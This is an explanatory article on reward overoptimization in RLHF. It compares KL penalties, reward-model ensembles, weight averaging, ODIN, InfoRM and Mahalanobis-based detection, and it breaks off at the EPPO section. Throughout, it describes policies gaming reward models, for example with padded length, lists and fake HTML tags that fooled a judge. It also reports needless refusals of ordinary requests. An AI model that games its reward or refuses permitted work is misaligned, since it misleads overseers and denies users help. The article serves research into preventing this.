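# Dacheng Tao's reward-hacking methods compared with other ways to limit reward overoptimization

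## What is reward overoptimization, and how far does a KL penalty prevent it?

Yuchun Miao, Dacheng Tao and colleagues proposed two ways to stop a language model from earning reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model that scores it. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compresses the reward model's internal representation of an answer. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EPPO, which penalizes a change in the language model's last layer. The main alternative methods are a KL penalty, ensembles of reward models, reward models with averaged weights, and ODIN. The KL penalty keeps the trained model near its starting point, and ODIN separates an answer's length from its quality.

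*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) later extended InfoRM. Miao is first author of all three papers, Lefei Zhang is corresponding author, and Tao is last author. Miao and Zhang are at Wuhan University, and Tao is at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

All these methods address reward overoptimization, in which training keeps raising a model's score on an imperfect measure while the quality it is meant to measure first improves and then declines. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Tao group's papers call it "reward hacking". Lambert (2025) distinguishes it from overfitting in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on, whereas an overoptimized model does get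 better at raising its score, but the score doesn't fully match the intended goal.

### How RLHF trains a model

Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences to train a language model in three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a pretrained model on prompts paired with answers that people wrote. The later stages build on the resulting SFT model.

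Next they train a reward model. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula assigns to the annotator's actual choice:

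loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When a reward model gives both answers the same score, the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the absolute level of a reward has no meaning. The loss also doesn't account for why annotators chose an answer. If they tend to choose long answers, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length. Miao and colleagues call this kind of error reward misgeneralization in the InfoRM paper.

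The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model, which researchers now call the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Much of the work on overoptimization uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in one update. The EPPO paper gives the usual objective: maximize the average, over prompts x and the policy's own answers y, of

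r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives the answer, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability the SFT model gives it, and β is a weight that developers choose. The second term is the KL penalty.

Users notice when the optimization goes too far. Lambert lists stock phrases, repetition, hedging and flattery among the common signs in early chat models. OpenAI researchers also saw optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. Needless refusals became a running joke in 2023. One chat model, asked how to kill a Linux process, declined to help harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Lambert warns against blaming RLHF alone for such cases, since system prompts and the developers' data guidelines also played a part.

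### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every step of a training run, so for years researchers saw the decline without measuring it carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score throughout. Later work, including the InfoRM paper, has reused the design.

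They optimized with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and also with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. One best-of-n example used a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer selected from 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The answer selected from 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times as high but a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy (at n = 30,000 the gold score for this riddle was back up to 0.55), but averages over many questions gave smooth curves.

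To put the runs on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimized policy had moved from the initial one by the KL divergence, the average of the log-ratio in the objective above. Best-of-n has a closed formula for it, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and counting the gold reward R from zero at the start, they fitted two laws:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
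- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward grows at first and b how fast the gain erodes.

If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n (coefficients invented for illustration), the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = a/(2b) = 2. This distance corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or an n of just under 150. The gold reward falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and to zero at d = 4, where the selected answers are no better than a random draw. Reaching d = 4 would take about 24 million samples per prompt, so it is hard to overoptimize this badly by accident with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update builds on the last and the distance keeps growing.

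Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. The law for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the origin, where it implies an infinite slope. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that this law also fits methods that train no separate reward model, when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted their data about equally well.

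Larger reward models are less prone to overoptimization. With the policy and the data fixed, b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In the reinforcement learning runs, a could be held constant across all proxy sizes. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds. Using a larger policy changed little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

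More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced its decline, though the coefficients showed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

These results come from a simulation, so the coefficients may not carry over to human feedback. A gold model cannot reproduce the gap between what annotators choose and what people want, and its errors may correlate with those of the proxies.

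### What the KL penalty does

If the damage grows with distance from the SFT model, an obvious remedy is to penalize that distance. For each token of an answer, the training software subtracts the SFT model's log-probability from the policy's and deducts β times the difference from the reward. If the policy gives a word a probability of 0.8 and the SFT model gave it 0.1, the difference is 2.08, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.21 points. There is no penalty for a word to which both models give the same probability. The penalty is therefore largest on text that the SFT model would almost never produce, which is also the text that the reward model has had the least chance to learn about.

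The policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the proxy score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Because the multiplier depends only on the proxy score, an answer that the proxy overrates by 3β ends up about 20 times as likely, relative to the rest, as its true quality would justify. A larger β reduces the effect of these errors, but it also reduces the effect of real improvements.

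Gao and colleagues tried a range of KL penalty weights on a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and found that the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A heavier penalty made the run settle at a lower divergence, but stopping an unpenalized run at that divergence would have given the same gold reward. In their setting, the penalty therefore acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They cautioned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

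Early stopping is still useful. Outside a simulation, there is no gold score to show when to stop training, but a KL penalty at least makes the run converge.

The Tao group objects that a penalty on token probabilities blocks harmless changes along with harmful ones. In their 2025 extension, Miao and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues for the claim that the penalty degrades performance. This overstates the earlier result, because Gao and colleagues found no gain at a given KL distance, not a loss. They do partly support the group's concern, noting that a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal within a small KL distance. Direct tests are needed to show how the penalty compares with InfoRM and EPPO.

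### When the penalty helps

More recent experiments show better results for the KL penalty, at least when the reward comes from a learned model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models against three kinds of reward. They compared no penalty, a KL penalty with a tuned weight, and their own method, gradient regularization, which penalizes large policy gradients and so steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward. The reward-model rows below give win rates against reference answers, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, and the other rows give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

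| Reward in training | Policy size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
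| Rule-based check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The collapse to 1.9% is an extreme case of overoptimization. In the judge experiments, training without the KL penalty produced answers full of extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge scored highly. A rule that checks the final answer gives the model much less to exploit, and in the experiments that used one, the penalty lowered the smallest model's score by about eight points.

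The reward-model rows don't fit well with the idea that a KL penalty is just early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped those runs early based on the training win rate, and the penalty still added four to nine points. This may be the sensitivity to hyperparameters that Gao and colleagues warned of. The two studies agree that adjusting β helps only to a limited extent. In a summarization task with a gold model, periodically resetting the reference model to the current policy raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β matched that result.

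How much a KL penalty helps also depends on the reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary proxy reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. When the reward model was tuned to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, the policy did better without the penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that the starting model matters as well. If that model is capable, the penalty preserves the diversity of its outputs but lowers training accuracy somewhat, and if it is weak, the penalty can hold back learning. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where the reward was the model's own certainty, the penalty slowed the collapse of training in several runs but did not prevent it.

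A KL penalty can also fail because of how it is implemented. PPO subtracts the KL estimate from the reward. GRPO, a newer algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, popularized adding it to the training loss instead. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) showed that using the plain log-ratio as the estimate gives the correct gradient on average in the reward. In the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so it adds only noise, and some of their runs became unstable. Models trained with the correct gradient did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. The rewards were automatic checks of the answer, so the result is more relevant to stability than to overoptimization.

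How much KL distance to allow depends on the amount of preference data, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Gao and colleagues had no clean law for this variable. In an idealized model where answers' gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, Aouad and colleagues proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Raising K beyond about log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimization, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL.

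They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted closely, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm did almost as well (R² of 0.990 versus 0.992). They optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting samples, and left training an actual policy to future work.

Current practice is similarly divided. Lambert, in the September 2026 version of the textbook, reports that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty. Many developers have dropped it for reasoning models trained on rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and report that Kimi kept the penalty for stability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed the penalty because the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of two GPUs. Lambert observes that many other regularizers appear in one generation of a model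 line and are gone by the next.

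## How do ensembles, weight averaging and ODIN make a reward model harder to exploit?

Ensembles, weight averaging and ODIN change the reward model itself, whereas a KL penalty leaves the model's errors in place and only limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. Ensembles and weight averaging combine several reward models in the hope that their errors differ and partly cancel out. ODIN targets one known error, the tendency to score long answers too highly.

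### Scoring with several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The researchers tried three ways to combine the scores r₁ … r_k of an answer into one reward R:

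- mean: R = (1/k) Σ rᵢ
- worst-case optimization (WCO): R = the lowest rᵢ
- uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO): R = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. In an invented example with three reward models, the rules choose differently:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | WCO | UWO (λ = 0.1) |
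|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 5 | −1 | 3.0 | −1 | 2.2 |
| Answer B | 3 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

A has the higher mean score, although one model rates it very badly. B scores higher under WCO and also under UWO, which subtracts 0.8 points from A for its variance of 8 and almost nothing from B. WCO and UWO therefore protect against an answer that only some of the models overrate. If all three models gave A a score of 5, A would rank first under every rule.

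Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation based on Gao and colleagues' experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They also trained a second set of reward models with 25% of the gold model's labels flipped, since human annotators typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time.

In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. A percentage gain in reward depends on where the scale's zero lies, so the shape of the curves is more informative. The gold score never declined with WCO or UWO, even at n = 12,500, but it did decline with the ensemble mean when the labels were noisy.

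PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the ensemble methods WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2, 20 times as large, which considerably lowered the final gold score.

Disagreement among the five models helps explain the difference between the rules. During PPO training with noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only by about 20% under UWO. The policy apparently exploited individual models' mistakes when it optimized the mean, since one model's mistakenly high score can raise the mean.

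Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, because every model has to score every answer. In Coste and colleagues' tests, four models did noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little. They argue that fine-tuning several copies of a small model still takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger one. The gains from ensembles also added to those from larger reward models and more data. Later researchers reduced the compute needed by sharing most of the network. Some gave one network several scoring heads, and others gave it several small sets of trainable weights, known as LoRA adapters. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which the LoRA version was more effective against reward hacking.

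### Errors that all the models share

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare "pretrain ensembles", whose members come from separate pretraining runs, with the less compute-intensive "finetune ensembles" that Coste and colleagues had used.

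The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they disagreed much more about answers that a policy had optimized. Two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first among 16 candidates more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers, so an ensemble of them was less diverse than it looked.

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine the absolute level of a reward, so one model may score all answers to a prompt higher than another does. The minimum or median across models is then meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on (r(chosen) + r(rejected))², which centres each pair of scores on zero and makes scores comparable across models.

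On a Reddit summarization task, the largest reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, and a larger T5 reward model then compared the chosen summaries with the SFT model's. The win rate was 85.3% for the average single model, 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 90% for a pretrain ensemble, with both ensembles using the mean of their members' scores. Pretrain ensembles were also the least prone to overoptimization in reinforcement learning. The rule for combining scores mattered little. The mean was usually at or near the top, and more cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the summarization task. The reward models in Coste and colleagues' main tests were smaller still and often had noisy labels, which may be why cautious rules helped there.

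Even pretrain ensembles did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking:

- A chat assistant trained to be helpful put about half its answers into list form. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had this form, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied far more from the original.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

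All the reward models scored these changes highly, so combining them could not help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the scores in an ensemble differ usefully on borderline answers, but that all the models can make the same mistake on answers far from their training data. Optimization pushes the policy towards such answers. They warn that other uncertainty estimates could fail in the same way if they ignore distance from the training data.

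The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Coste and colleagues used a reward model as their gold standard and trained the proxies on its labels, so a bias that both shared would not have counted as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this problem. Their T5 judge, trained on the same preference data as the proxies, detected less reward hacking than PaLM-2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. Ensembles reliably reduce errors that vary between training runs, including those caused by random label noise, but do little about a bias in the preference data itself.

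More recent work has not overturned this conclusion. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) repeats that the reward models in an ensemble share some failures even when they are pretrained separately, and examines when averaging helps at all. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for a reward model that predicts a distribution of possible rewards for each answer, which can be used to calculate a cautious score for training.

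### Averaging weights

Weight-averaged reward models, or WARM, avoid most of the running cost of an ensemble. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned M reward models and averaged their parameters one by one:

φ_WARM = (1/M) Σ φᵢ

Here φᵢ is the weights of model i. The result is a single network of the original size, so scoring an answer takes the same compute as with one reward model, but developers still have to train all M models.

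Weight averaging works for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network because fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so the models stay close enough to average. Averaging two networks trained from scratch usually produces nonsense, because a neural network can store the same feature in many different places. Ramé and colleagues tested this by averaging the weights of two reward models in varying proportions. The combined model was at least as accurate as the weighted average of the two models' accuracies, a property called linear mode connectivity.

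The models also have to differ, or averaging gains nothing. The researchers varied the data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and started the runs from different checkpoints of one SFT run. But weight averaging works only if the models share pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that shared pretraining limits diversity. Unlike an ordinary ensemble, WARM can't combine models from separate pretraining runs.

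Weight averaging copes better with wrong labels than an ensemble does. Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels and compared WARM with an ensemble of the same two models. WARM fitted fewer of the flipped labels and was more accurate on summaries from unfamiliar sources. They explain this with a simplified two-layer model. If a fraction p of training runs learns a feature, a large ensemble gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while weight averaging gives it p², because averaging scales the feature by p in each layer. Suppose nine runs in ten learn a real sign of quality and one in ten learns a quirk of some mislabelled examples. The ensemble gives the real sign 9 times as much weight as the quirk, and weight averaging gives it 81 times as much.

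Under the same formula, a feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight, even if it is misleading. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, WARM will probably do the same.

The main WARM experiment trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. A large PaLM language model supplied the preference labels and judged the results. After 3,500 steps, a policy trained with an average of six reward models beat the SFT model on 99.8% of prompts. It won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. Averaging ten models delayed overoptimization further but did not improve peak performance, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate. WARM worked best with a lighter KL penalty than a single reward model needed.

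WARM beat a two-model ensemble in these experiments, even when WARM also combined only two models. Computing limits kept the researchers from testing larger ensembles, so the 79.4% figure doesn't show that WARM would beat one. The PaLM model that judged the outputs had also produced the training labels, so the results measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

### ODIN and the preference for long answers

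*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the bias towards long answers that reward models pick up from annotators. In its test data, the preferred answer was longer in 66% of comparisons. Reward models trained on such data are likely to share the bias, so averaging them offers little protection.

ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, that read the same internal features. One head produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. During training, their sum takes the place of the single score in the Bradley-Terry loss. An added term pulls the two apart:

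length loss = |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

L is the number of tokens in the answer, and ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of examples. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score doesn't correlate with length at all. Another term pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards a right angle, so that the heads use different parts of the features. Normalizing the weights prevents the network from satisfying both terms by setting the quality head's weights to zero.

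The length head can capture the effect of length on annotators' choices, so the quality head is less likely to learn it. Developers then discard the length head and use only r_Q in reinforcement learning. The extra head adds almost no computation.

*ODIN* measures how much this changes the reward model. The correlation below is Kendall's τ, which compares the ranking of answers by score with their ranking by length.

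| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the longer answer was preferred | Accuracy when the shorter answer was preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.422 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, length loss only | −0.04 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN, both added terms | 0.008 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappears, and overall accuracy falls by less than one point. But when annotators preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still picked the wrong one more than half the time.

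Testing the policies was harder, because GPT-4, the judge, also favours long answers. Chen and colleagues therefore trained many policies with different settings and compared each with the SFT model, Vicuna-7B, on 300 prompts. They summarized the verdicts as a win score:

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / prompts

A policy with 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties would score 70. The researchers plotted each policy's win score against its average answer length and compared each method's Pareto front, the best scores it reached at each length, so a policy that scores higher only by writing more gains no advantage.

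ODIN's front was higher than the ordinary reward model's at every length from 210 tokens upwards (the SFT model averaged 220), both with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm. The search over settings was larger for the ordinary reward model, and included caps on the reward and direct penalties on length. A heavier KL penalty kept answers short but lowered the win score. Eight college students compared answers of similar average length and preferred those from ODIN policies to those from policies trained with a length penalty.

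Later papers find gaps in this evidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that GPT-4 scored most policies only against the SFT model. The only direct comparison was with a length penalty, so no head-to-head test measures ODIN's gain over an uncorrected reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) measured how much the average reward varied between groups of answers of different lengths. The variance was 0.12 for ODIN and 0.03 for CausalRM, the paper's own method. Reward can vary with length even when the overall correlation is zero, for example if medium-length answers score highest.

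ODIN's main limitation is that developers must identify the bias in advance and be able to measure it. Length is easy to measure by counting tokens, but there is no such simple measure for flattery or false confidence. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) makes this objection to ODIN and similar methods, and Chen and colleagues left other kinds of reward hacking to future work. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a single bias shifts optimization pressure elsewhere. For instance, a policy that can no longer increase its reward by writing longer responses might start producing more of the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

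## How do InfoRM and EPPO use a network's internal representations?

InfoRM and EPPO, unlike ODIN, don't require developers to identify a bias in advance. Both assume that reward hacking can be detected in a network's internal representations, whatever form it takes in the text.

### InfoRM's information bottleneck

An ordinary reward model turns an answer into a vector of several thousand numbers and computes the score from it, and the Bradley-Terry loss sets no limit on what that vector can hold. InfoRM adds a cost for keeping information. In the InfoRM paper, Miao and colleagues state the goal as maximizing

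I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

X is the text the reward model reads, Y is the annotators' ranking, and S is the model's internal, or latent, representation of the text. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is large when S predicts the ranking well, and the second is large when S still reveals a lot about the text after the ranking is known. The weight β sets the trade-off between them and is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.

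Mutual information between long texts and vectors is impractical to compute, so the researchers maximize a lower bound instead. They first replace I(X; S | Y) with I(X; S), which is at least as large, and then replace that with a KL divergence that has a simple formula. The resulting reward model scores an answer in three steps:

1. An encoder, which is a language model with an extra linear layer, outputs a mean m and a spread v for each dimension of a short vector.
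2. The model draws the vector at random: s = m + v × ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise.
3. A small decoder network g turns s into a score.

Training maximizes, over pairs of answers,

log σ(g(s_chosen) − g(s_rejected)) − β (KL_chosen + KL_rejected)

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. Each KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution for that answer is from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and spread 1 in every dimension. For one dimension with mean m and spread v, the term equals ½(m² + v² − 1 − ln v²). If the encoder outputs m = 0 and v = 1 for every answer, the KL term is zero, but s is pure noise that the decoder can't use. A precise signal such as m = 2 and v = 0.1 has a KL term of 3.8 nats, which becomes a penalty of 0.38 after multiplying by β = 0.1. Going from a coin flip to a perfect prediction improves the Bradley-Terry objective by only 0.69, so precise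 signals are worthwhile only if they improve the predictions substantially.

This KL term applies during reward model training, before reinforcement learning starts, and compares an internal vector with a fixed Gaussian. It is separate from the KL penalty on the policy, and developers can use either without the other.

In the original experiments, a 128-dimensional vector and β = 0.1 worked best. Each was the largest value the researchers considered. In the 2025 extension's tests, signs of hacking appeared late in training when β was below 0.1, but not when it was 0.1 or above, which supports the original choice of β.

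Whether a bottleneck removes a bias depends on the preference data. If length helps predict annotators' choices, keeping it improves the first term of the objective. Compression can discard length only if the vector already contains something that makes it redundant, such as the amount of useful detail. Miao and colleagues argue that people care about detail rather than length itself. On about a dozen datasets, policies trained with InfoRM wrote clearly shorter answers than policies trained with an ordinary reward model. This fits their explanation, although we can't tell from the shorter answers which features the reward model dropped.

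They also cite a theorem that puts an upper bound on the reward model's error on new examples, and the bound is lower when S contains less information about X. But the theorem only covers examples from the same distribution as the training data, and the policy's responses move away from that distribution as optimization proceeds.

### Hacked answers as outliers

InfoRM's compressed vectors can also help identify hacked answers. Miao and colleagues collected answers to the same prompts from the SFT model and from policies after reinforcement learning, and asked GPT-4 to mark the hacked ones. They then plotted the vectors that InfoRM's encoder produced for all the answers. The trained policies' normal answers overlapped with the SFT answers, while most hacked answers lay well outside them. The pattern appeared on 16 datasets and with every InfoRM setting they tried. In the extension, they found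 it again with four language models on 15 datasets.

The plots used t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two. It keeps neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances, so the size of a gap in the plot may not match its size in the original space. The extension's distance measurements in the original space are therefore stronger evidence.

The researchers did not see the pattern reliably in an ordinary reward model. Its vectors were more scattered, and some outliers were normal answers. This is probably because InfoRM's KL term pulls the vectors for familiar answers into one compact cloud. The researchers show the contrast in a pair of plots but give no error rates for the two models. If the contrast holds, detecting hacking this way requires an InfoRM model, though the policy being tested can have been optimized against a different reward model.

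The first detector, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), groups the policy's answers into clusters. It multiplies each cluster's size by the distance from its centre to the nearest SFT answer, then adds the results. In one run with an ordinary reward model, CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared. The researchers proposed stopping training when CSI changes by more than ten times its average earlier change. They acknowledged that the detector lags somewhat and requires generating answers to test prompts during training.

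### From a distance to a test and a penalty

The 2025 version replaces clusters with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a cloud relative to the cloud's spread in each direction:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

μ is the average vector of the SFT answers, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. If the SFT vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. This gives a p-value, the probability that an ordinary SFT answer would lie at least as far from μ.

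Take an invented cloud in two dimensions, centred on zero, with a variance of 1 horizontally and 0.04 vertically:

| Point | Straight-line distance | D² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.32 |
| (0, 1) | 1.0 | 25 | 0.000004 |

The second point is closer to the centre, but it is five standard deviations out in a direction where SFT answers hardly vary. About a third of ordinary answers would lie at least as far out as the first point. On Llama2-7B, the Mahalanobis distance put hacked answers in a separate group. With straight-line distance, they overlapped heavily with normal answers, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all answers.

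An answer counts as an outlier if its p-value is below a threshold such as 0.01. In 128 dimensions, ordinary answers have an average D² of 128, and a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a D² of about 168. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of a policy's answers that are outliers. With an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

However, the 0.01 threshold is not a true false-alarm rate, because the researchers alter the data before the test. They transform the vectors to make hacked answers stand out more, and they keep only samples within a high-probability region so that the data look more Gaussian. Removing the most unusual SFT answers narrows the cloud, so more than 1% of ordinary answers may fall outside the threshold. MOP is therefore better for tracking a run over time or comparing runs than for estimating how many answers are hacked.

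MOP can guide early stopping even when there is no gold score. When Miao and colleagues used it to decide when to stop a run with an ordinary reward model, the resulting policy did better than one trained with a KL penalty.

The same distance can serve as a penalty during reinforcement learning. Information Bottleneck Latent regularization (IBL) changes the reward to

r(x) − γ D(x)

The researchers found that γ = 0.1 worked best. With that weight, the first point in the table would lose 0.15 points of reward and the second would lose 0.5. In 128 dimensions, a typical SFT answer has a distance of about 11 and loses 1.1 points, so a new answer's penalty relative to a typical one depends on how much further out it lies.

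A policy trained with IBL can use words that the SFT model rarely would, as long as the encoder still places the answer near the SFT cloud. Miao and colleagues call this a "distribution-level" constraint, in contrast to the KL penalty on individual tokens. But IBL scores each answer separately, so a policy that always gave answers near the centre of the cloud would receive a smaller penalty than the SFT model. It also penalizes a hacked answer and an excellent one equally if they are equally far from the cloud. Because IBL penalizes the same distance that MOP uses to flag outliers, the low MOP of policies trained with IBL is not independent evidence of better answers.

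IBL needs little extra computation. The researchers calculate μ and Σ once, before training, and InfoRM's encoder already produces the vector s when it scores an answer. They compare IBL's computation, which is proportional to k² for a vector of k dimensions, with that of a KL penalty, which is proportional to vocabulary size. For k = 128, k² is about 16,000, compared with vocabulary sizes of 30,000 to 150,000. For k = 256, it is about 66,000, so the advantage can disappear with a small vocabulary. A bigger practical benefit may be that IBL doesn't need the SFT model in memory during training.

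The extension also justifies IBL theoretically as equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, in which the policy maximizes the lowest reward consistent with the preference data. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the true weights lie within a range around the estimates. The lowest possible reward for an answer is then the estimated reward minus a constant times a Mahalanobis distance, which has the same form as IBL.

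The proof relies on assumptions that the experiments don't meet exactly. It assumes that InfoRM's decoder is a weighted sum, but the decoder is a small neural network. It also treats the preference data as samples from the SFT model, but the main experiments used Anthropic's existing preference datasets and SFT models trained on other data. Finally, it assumes that the chosen and rejected answers are independent, although both respond to the same prompt. The proof is a reasonable motivation for IBL, but its guarantee doesn't extend to the model that the researchers trained.

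### Energy loss and EPPO

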